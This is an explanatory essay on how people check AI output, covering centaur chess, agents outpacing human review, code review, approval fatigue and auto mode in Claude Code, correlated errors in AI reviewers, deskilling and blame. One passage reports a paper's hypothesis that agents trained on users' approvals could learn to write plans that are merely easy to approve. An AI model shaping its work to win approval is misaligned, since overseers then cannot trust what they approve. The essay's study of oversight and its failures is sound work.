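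Half the recommendations were also wrong, far more than most people would accept from a tool they use every day. When errors are rare, a warning system may produce mostly false alarms, and people may learn to ignore it. The doctors saw only six cases, so they had little time to learn to ignore the warnings or to tire of approving recommendations.

People may also check better if they find out afterwards whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2024 meta-analysis and found better results in experiments that combined explanations from the AI with feedback on the outcome. People often get no such feedback at work. If the manager wrongly overrules the AI on a refund and the directors never notice, she will probably make the same mistake next month.

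### What happened in chess

Chess is the best-known example of people and machines doing better together, and of that advantage fading. From 2005 to 2008, the website PlayChess hosted eight large "freestyle" tournaments in which people could use any computer help, according to University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, teams of people and chess programs, known as centaurs, did better than the best humans and the best programs alone. By then, the programs were already stronger than any human player. A person who knows where a stronger machine is weak can therefore improve on it, even though the averages from Vaccaro and colleagues might seem to rule this out.

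In centaur chess, the person's main job was usually to choose between programs that recommended different moves, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). This stopped being useful once the programs were so strong that overruling one rarely helped. Choosing became worthwhile again later, when there were programs that played in very different ways, but by 2024 another program was choosing instead of a person.

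People seem to have remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which discusses a database from 2018, still describes research into opening moves as joint work between person and machine. However, *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, lists 126 games from the world championship final that began in 2022, and all were draws. The next final had produced 13 draws and no wins when the post appeared.

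A forum post is a weak source, and the draws don't prove that the players contributed nothing, since a program playing alone might have lost a few of those games. But they suggest that neither side could find errors to exploit. In the formula's terms, a was close to 1, so a player who overruled the program was much more likely to make a move worse than to correct an error. According to the same post, a qualifying event that began in 2024 had 136 draws and one decisive game, which the loser lost by playing a move outside the program's top five suggestions.

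## What happens when AI produces more than people can check?

A human check can improve a result only if someone has time to do it. The sales manager can spend 34 minutes checking one report a month. But if her agent wrote a report on each of 40 customers every week, checking each one as carefully would take her about 23 hours, more than half her working week.

### Agents waiting for people

Anthropic's staff already have more AI output than they can check. Their agents work six hours for every hour an employee works. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to one by August 2026, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the workforce study by Wilmers and colleagues. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents had overtaken people in hours worked only in March.

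Agents spent about 80% of the time in a session waiting for a person to answer. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce. They also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly figures as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

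But nobody needs to read all of it. The sales manager doesn't read the program that adds up her orders if its total matches the accounts. We can tell from the 424 hours that engineers can't check their agents' work just by reading it, but not how much of the work goes unchecked.

The 80% figure is also easy to misread. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and it may matter very little. Suppose an agent works for five minutes and then needs five minutes of the manager's attention. With one agent, she gets six pieces of work an hour. With two, she can attend to one while the other works, and she gets twelve. With five, she still gets twelve because she has no more attention to give, and each agent waits 80% of the time. The last three agents don't increase output, but she loses almost nothing by letting them wait.

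The six-to-one ratio depends on generous definitions. Wilmers and colleagues add up the hours of all the helper agents that one agent starts, and assume that employees work 40 hours a week. If staff work longer, the ratio is too high. Anthropic also makes the product and has not published the raw data, and it tripled in size within a year. Its engineers now each submit about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, but Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's warning that more code isn't necessarily better.

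### Managing the agents

Employees responded by spending more time writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The number of standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, according to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026).

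These percentages are rough because an automatic classifier judged 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. A two-minute session also presumably counted as much as a two-hour one, so the percentages don't show that employees spend 22% of their working time on meta-work.

Some of the meta-work is deciding which agent to answer first. One engineer compared the agents to children who raise the alarm just as loudly over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor understanding of what the person is doing and how urgent it is. Staff have therefore built an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Agents also rely on outdated records. One employee's name was on an old document about company merchandise, so agents kept asking that person for T-shirts and mugs long after somebody else should have been handling those requests.

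The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains part of the increase, but meeting time is up 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone, perhaps because they now have more decisions to agree on and less code to write.

### Supervising AI in other offices

In Anthropic's November interviews at 58 client companies, people said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Surveys from companies with a commercial interest in the subject suggest that supervising AI has become a large part of office work.

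Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* reports that office workers spend 6.4 hours a week "botsitting", or supervising AI systems. This much-repeated figure comes from Glean, a company that sells AI for the workplace. Its research institute surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in December 2025 and January 2026, half in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia, according to HR Dive. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) blames the lost gains on a lack of context. Glean has a commercial interest in that explanation because it can offer to supply the context.

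If the 11 hours saved don't already exclude time spent botsitting, supervision uses up more than half of them. About 75% of the workers said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of it. Both can be true, since employees don't necessarily use the time they save for the company.

In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), nearly half of respondents said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, which can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

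### Reviewing twice as much code

The best evidence on what happens to checking comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. Output would be measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

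The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the changes got bigger. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output per developer by between 1.5 and 2.09. The range is wide because much of the increase happened for everyone at once, whether or not they used AI.

The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

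| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through without any human review grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add, so the lack of comments alone doesn't prove that people were skimming.

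The developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may be because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because human reviewers had never caught many of the errors that force a team to undo a change. The measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, so He and colleagues are cautious. The results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but a slow one could have gone unnoticed.

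The company is also a favourable case because it gave developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects. Even there, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval.

### More code, few extra users

Other late steps besides review also hold work up. Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that tools that complete code as people type raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers with AI started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

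Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap. Agents that work alone can't release software, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases, and 140% is probably the fairer figure to compare with 30%. The gap is still large, and the researchers attribute it to human steps that AI hasn't changed, such as reviewing and testing.

Researchers found that four app stores have had more new apps since early 2025, but no matching increase in downloads or user reviews. Checking apps faster wouldn't solve that problem. An app can work perfectly and still have no users because nobody first asked whether people wanted it.

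Academic publishing has a similar bottleneck. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles, which summarise a field, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. arXiv said generative AI had made such papers fast and easy to write, hundreds were arriving each month, and its moderators lacked the time to deal with them.

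The software company let more work through with less human review, whereas arXiv tried to reduce submissions. arXiv's rule leaves the checking to journal and conference reviewers, who have to find time for it, and may delay a good review article for months.

### When making is cheap and checking is expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a general explanation of why AI can produce more than people can check. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. In the paper's model, the cost to automate a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost to verify the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. As a result, agents can do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the measurability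 gap.

The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples here come from the office furniture company.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Monthly totals that the accounts can confirm |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Explanations of why each of 5,000 customers left |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Upholstering a chair |
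| Pure tacit | No | No | Judging whether a new supplier will prove loyal |

According to the model, people first used AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results in seconds. Agents now take on longer tasks that are harder to check, but competition still pushes firms to use agents. A firm that skips checking keeps all the savings, while other people bear some of the damage.

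In the manager's calculation, delegating the report with a 15-minute check took 126 minutes on average, compared with 120 by hand, because each missed error took 600 minutes to fix. If the directors and customers lose 500 of those minutes and she loses only 100, her own average time falls to about 66 minutes. Delegating then saves her a lot of time, even though it takes more time for everyone combined. Catalini and colleagues fear that such choices could add up to a "hollow economy", which produces a lot of output but little of real use.

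### Does checking have to take human time?

The model holds only if more checking keeps requiring more human time. That is true of some checks, but a person can sometimes write a check once and let a machine repeat it.

Suppose the manager spends 15 minutes checking each report by hand. In two hours, she could build a test that compares the totals with the accounts and looks for refunds, which would cut her checking to three minutes per report. Saving 12 minutes each time, she would recover the two hours after ten reports, and her average time per report, including building the test, would keep falling as she checked more. Reaching ten reports would take ten months at one a month, but less than two days at 40 a week.

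She still has to spend time on the test at the start, because somebody has to decide that refunds don't count as sales. The test finds only the kinds of error she thought of. A report can pass with the right total but a wrong explanation of why sales fell, and no accounts department has a correct explanation to compare it with.

Human time therefore limits how many new kinds of work people can check more than how much work of the same kind they can check. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this by advising companies to invest in better monitoring and in reliable data to check results against. Their prediction is most convincing for work that is different every time or has no agreed right answer, but too pessimistic about routine work with a clear test.

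### Approval fatigue

Many companies have tried to keep people in control by having the AI ask before it acts. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93% for the share of these requests that users approved, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts it at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful person will approve 97.

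According to Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 out of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of them, or 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue made people miss more dangerous commands, but it can't be the main problem, because they missed 83% even when they were fresh. Regular breaks would therefore help only a little. Perhaps many users can't tell what the commands will do, or don't expect any of them to do harm.

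Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so people may read it more carefully than code. Plans may also need changing more often. If a company can ask users to review only a few things, it would probably do better to ask about plans.

### Asking less often

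In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. In this mode, the classifier decides whether an action is safe to run. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic designed both the test and the product and benefits when agents run for longer, so an outside test would be useful. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that some of it would remain even if the test were considerably biased.

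People can also choose which actions need their approval. Fortin, whose company sells a tool for managing approval requests, recommends a short list of actions, such as sending anything outside the team, deleting data and spending money. Anthropic's February study found that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its API appeared irreversible. If that share held in Claude Code, a person who approved only irreversible actions would get about one request every three 40-action sessions.

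Another option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where its commands can't damage anything outside. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

All these methods protect against harmful actions more than against wrong answers. Counting refunds as sales doesn't delete or spend anything, so the agent would never ask the manager to approve it. The agent would ask before sending the report, because that is irreversible, but by then the manager would have to find the mistake herself.

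### Checking a sample

Someone who can't check everything can check a random sample. Sampling works better as output grows. The manager needed 115 error-free reports before she could stop checking, which would take more than nine years at one report a month, but less than three weeks at 40 a week.

The estimate also depends on how many errors she notices. If she notices 70% of them, finding none in 115 reports shows only that the error rate is probably below about 3.7%, rather than 2.6%. Sampling also measures errors without removing many of them. If she then checks one report in ten, at least nine-tenths of the errors will still go out on average. That may be fine for internal summaries, but not for invoices. She would also have to draw a new sample when a new model or refund policy made the old one unrepresentative.

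### AI that checks AI

An AI reviewer is the most obvious answer to the shortage of human time because it can read everything and doesn't get tired. But it may make the same mistakes as the AI it reviews. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence. Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI* that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors.

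Suppose 10 out of 100 reports contain an error and an AI reviewer catches 80% of errors. Two errors get through. If a second reviewer also catches 80%, and its misses have nothing to do with the first reviewer's, only 0.4 get through on average.

Suppose that five of the ten errors come from a misunderstanding that all three AIs share, such as counting refunds as sales. Neither reviewer catches any of those five. The first catches four of the other five, which leaves six errors in total, and the second leaves 5.2. More reviewers of the same kind could not bring the total below five. A manager who assumed that the reviewers made unrelated mistakes would expect 0.4 errors after two reviews, when the actual number is 13 times as high.

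So the number of real AI reviewers matters less than how much they overlap with the systems they check, which probably depends on the task. Anthropic's classifier only has to judge whether a command is dangerous, and it can do that without information about what the user wants. A reviewer of the sales report needs the directors' definition of sales. If it sees only the manager's original request, it lacks that definition, just as the AI that wrote the report did.

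Using a different model may therefore help less than giving the reviewer different information, such as the total from the accounts department. The manager could also plant known errors in old reports and count how many the reviewer finds, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If the reviewer catches wrong dates but misses refund errors, the manager can let it check the dates and check the refunds herself.

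## Do people keep the skills that directing and checking require?

The sales manager can check the refunds herself because she spent years writing the report by hand. Now that an agent writes it, she no longer gets that practice, and her successor may never get any. Psychologists studied this problem in factories long before people prompted AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, looked at what automatic control left for people to do in industrial plants and aircraft (*Ironies of Automation*, 1983). She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators still do whatever the designer couldn't automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

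Operators usually have to intervene because something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than everyday work. But they now have less skill than they once did, because the machine does the everyday work that kept them in practice.

Physical skills fade when people don't use them, especially fine control and timing. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators come to understand an industrial plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, and a classroom course can't replace that. They also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Some used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do before an emergency.

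Watching the machine is hard in itself. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also expected the problem to grow. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. She suggested letting operators run the plant manually for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automatic systems might need the most training, because they would rarely have to step in.

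### What carries over to prompting

People who prompt all day write requests, read results and make choices, so they are much busier than an operator watching dials. The half-hour limit applies better to people who approve one harmless command after another, or who glance at a scheduled report every month.

Most prompted work can also wait. A pilot may have seconds to take over, but a manager who finds a wrong total can spend an hour on it. Bainbridge herself thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure.

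Her point about knowledge applies better. In Claude Code, people make most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions, so they stay in practice at deciding what to do but get little practice doing it. How much this matters depends on whether checking requires experience of the work. The manager can decide to leave out refunds without knowing how to write the formula. But to work out why two totals differ, she may need to know how the order system records a refund, which she learned by handling orders.

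Bainbridge also wondered whether operators might learn less about the plant from a very clear display, since people remember what they have had to think about. An agent's well-written summary could have the same effect.

### Learning less, losing a skill and not using it

People use the word "deskilling" for several things. A new employee who has AI write every report may never learn to reconcile the totals. A manager may have known how and forgotten, or she may still know how but have stopped doing it. This last case matters only if she needs the skill again.

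*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that somebody once had, and treats this as the easiest problem to fix, in principle, by bringing back the practice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses a broader test, which is whether people make worse decisions without AI than they would have made if they had never had it. By that test, a trainee who improves more slowly because of AI counts as deskilled, even though she has not lost any skill.

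### Learning with AI

The best-known experiment on programmers measures learning, because none of the participants already had the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, and Tamkin works at Anthropic.

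The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though it is about 15% of the available points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI didn't. The largest gap in scores was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

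The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
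| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Two people had the AI write their code and still got the best scores, so delegating the work may not stop someone learning from it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who wanted to understand Trio might have done well anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents because they require less thought about what to ask.

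Larger experiments had similar results, at least for people who ask AI for answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more without it. In the first experiment, those who had used AI skipped more of the final problems and solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the others.

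That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that cutoff by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

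In the second experiment, most people with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had access but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the group that never had access, although neither group had used AI. Stronger participants probably chose not to use the AI, so some of the difference between the answer and hint groups may also come from differences in the people who chose each approach.

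The AI users most likely did worse because the other group had just practised on 11 problems and they hadn't, not because they forgot fractions in 15 minutes. Losing the AI without warning may also have discouraged them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and that people asked more often when help cost less.

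AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on tests taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

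The difference may depend on which work the AI replaces. With fractions, the AI did the work that the final test measured. With the essays, students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which probably taught them more about the topic. The manager may learn more about her customers if an agent saves her time by formatting her charts, but less if it investigates why they left.

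Evidence from longer periods is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. Perhaps the elite users practised with AI while the others let it replace practice, but the study was observational, so it can't show whether this explains the difference.

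### Have experienced doctors lost skills?

The strongest evidence that people may lose a skill they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

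The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without it, a large drop for doctors with that much experience.

The study wasn't randomised, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other criticisms, including that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking and that the number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly. That number did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, which weakens the second criticism, but the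 number of advanced adenomas didn't change.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
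|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty also rules out a drop as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully on days without AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over about a year and a half could have hidden some loss. A few of them also did fewer than 30 examinations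 in the last phase.

### Helping people stay able to check

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can follow, so she takes shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. She then thinks less about the work, knows less about it and reviews the next piece less well.

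The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything easy to read, the agents will learn to write plans that are easy to approve. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper doesn't show that it has.

Their slogan probably goes too far, because careful checking is also practice. The developers who questioned the AI about its code were overseeing it, and they learned a lot. People seem to risk losing their skills mainly when they approve work without understanding it.

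Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The examples here apply them to the sales report.

| Remedy | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make people think before they decide | She estimates October's sales before opening the draft | It takes time, and users may dislike it |
| Choose carefully what needs approval | She reviews finished batches of work | A batch can hide the one choice that matters |
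| Monitor the reviewer | A colleague plants a wrong total to see if she finds it | Her employer could use the results to rate her |
| Train people and keep them in practice | She writes two reports a year by hand | She gives up the time AI would save |
| Provide breaks and rotate tasks | She and a colleague take turns | The colleague has to understand refunds |
| Design the job to reward good checking | Someone with nothing to gain from the report approves it | A small company may have nobody suitable |

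The paper is a position paper that reports no trial of these remedies and calls for others to evaluate them. Trials of similar ideas have had mixed results. Doctors who wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's did no better overall, while warnings about doubtful advice helped. Breaks may achieve little when people miss most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. All these tests measured accuracy on the day, so they don't show whether any remedy preserves skill over months or years.

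Bainbridge objected long ago to making a machine fail more often just to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting it. Planting errors may cause less distrust if the manager learns afterwards which errors were planted.

Regular practice without AI is the simplest remedy and may take little extra time. By the earlier figures, the manager takes 120 minutes to write the report herself and an average of 84 to delegate it with a 34-minute check. Writing two reports a year herself would therefore take a little over an hour more than delegating them. The extra time would be far greater in work where AI saves days.

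### Where will the next experts come from?

Catalini and colleagues describe this problem across a whole profession and call it the Missing Junior Loop. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, but firms hire fewer of them once AI does that work more cheaply. Each firm saves money now, but years later too few people can check what the AI produces.

With simpler letters, their equation for how expertise changes over time is

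δ × E^γ × (W + σV)^(1 − γ) − fS

Here E is time spent on education, W on routine work and V on simulated practice. S is existing expertise, and f is the share of it that fades. The number σ, from 0 to 1, is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. The number γ sets how much theory matters relative to practice, and δ sets the overall speed of learning. Because the equation multiplies education by practice, someone with no practice gains no expertise, however long she studies.

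Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so γ is 0.5. If a trainee's routine work falls from 20 hours a week to five, she gains expertise half as fast and ends up with half as much in the long run. If simulation teaches half as well as real work, she needs 30 hours of it to replace the 15 she lost.

The equation counts only routine work and simulation as practice. In the model, a trainee who directs an AI and studies its output gains nothing from doing so. This is hard to reconcile with the developers who learned by questioning the AI's code. One could add prompted work to the equation with its own σ, which would probably be high for trainees who try to understand the output and close to zero for those who paste it in.

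Catalini and colleagues call their other mechanism the Codifier's Curse. Whenever an expert corrects an AI's mistake or grades its work, she leaves a record that can help the AI handle the next case without her. The manager leaves such a record when she writes her refund rule in the instruction file. Refusing to share what they know wouldn't protect experts for long, because someone else with the same knowledge could be paid to share it.

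How quickly this makes an expert unnecessary depends on how much of her knowledge she can write down and how long it stays true. Writing it down can also help junior staff learn it. The two mechanisms make each other worse only if AI acquires the experts' existing knowledge but people must still judge new cases.

Catalini and colleagues don't consider this outcome inevitable. AI could also create realistic practice cases for each trainee, which might teach them faster than routine work does. But someone would have to pay for that practice, whereas juniors used to earn money while they learned. The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured how quickly expertise would decline.

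### Directing AI as a skill

People may also be replacing old skills with new ones. Managers have a slightly higher success rate in Claude Code, and Anthropic suggests this may be because management skills also work on agents. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, found that some had used AI to learn things they needed for their jobs. Others handed tasks to it without much thought, and the researchers treat deciding when to delegate as a skill that people can lose.

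People may also need only modest expertise, since those with a working grasp of a field seem to get most of the benefit in Claude Code. If so, trainees might need much less routine practice than their predecessors had, though a few people would still need deep knowledge for the hardest cases.

Some old skills may matter less, including debugging, where the developers learning Trio fell furthest behind. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. But people who debug less get less practice, and the errors that remain may be the difficult ones, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

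Anthropic's figures also can't show whether people will keep acquiring working knowledge of their fields. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records mostly capture people using skills they already have, while experiments can measure new learning only on a much smaller scale. The accountant who catches a mistake in Claude's month-end script probably learned about such mistakes by closing the books herself. A new accountant who has always had an AI close the books could give the same instructions and miss the mistake.

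## Who is responsible for the result?

If the new accountant misses the mistake in the month-end script, her name is still on the accounts. Whether she is responsible for the mistake depends on what people mean by "responsible". They may want to know who caused it, who could have prevented it, who bears the consequences, or who would have got the credit if the accounts had been right. These questions usually have the same answer when one person does a job by hand, but often have different answers when that person uses AI.

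Suppose the office furniture company has an agent write to 40 customers every Friday with special offers. The sales manager has to approve the letters in an hour, which gives her 90 seconds per letter, and she can't see the agent's price list. The IT department has given the agent last year's list by mistake, so one letter offers 30% off desks when the company now gives 10%. She approves it, and the customer orders 200 desks with a list price of €300 each, so the company gets €12,000 less than it should.

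| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the wrong offer? | IT, the agent and the manager | It took an old list, a letter based on it and an approval |
| Who had control? | Mainly the director who set up the process | He decided how much time and information she had |
| Who is legally liable? | Probably the company | It made the offer, unless the customer should have spotted the mistake |
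| Who gets the credit if the letters sell desks? | The manager | Her name is at the bottom |

The manager did have some control, because she could have withheld her approval. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses an older distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which comes from initiative and information. The manager had formal authority but very little real authority.

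### Blaming the nearest person

The manager may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at this.

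Responsibility is harder to judge in a later case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but federal investigators also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention.

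Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. The nearest person sometimes deserves the blame. One reasonable test is whether a careful person with the same time and information would have caught the error. In the manager's position, with 90 seconds and no price list, a careful person probably wouldn't have.

### When the AI is an "employee"

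People can also shift responsibility onto the machine. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin. When there is an error, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

Wiles and colleagues tested whether such labels change how managers check work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their employer listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Later, 813 of the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. Some were told that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, some that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and some that it was a human employee called Alex.

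The label made no significant difference across all the managers, but it did matter among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. The table gives approximate results for that group.

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review, with a penalty for asking unnecessarily | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
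| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

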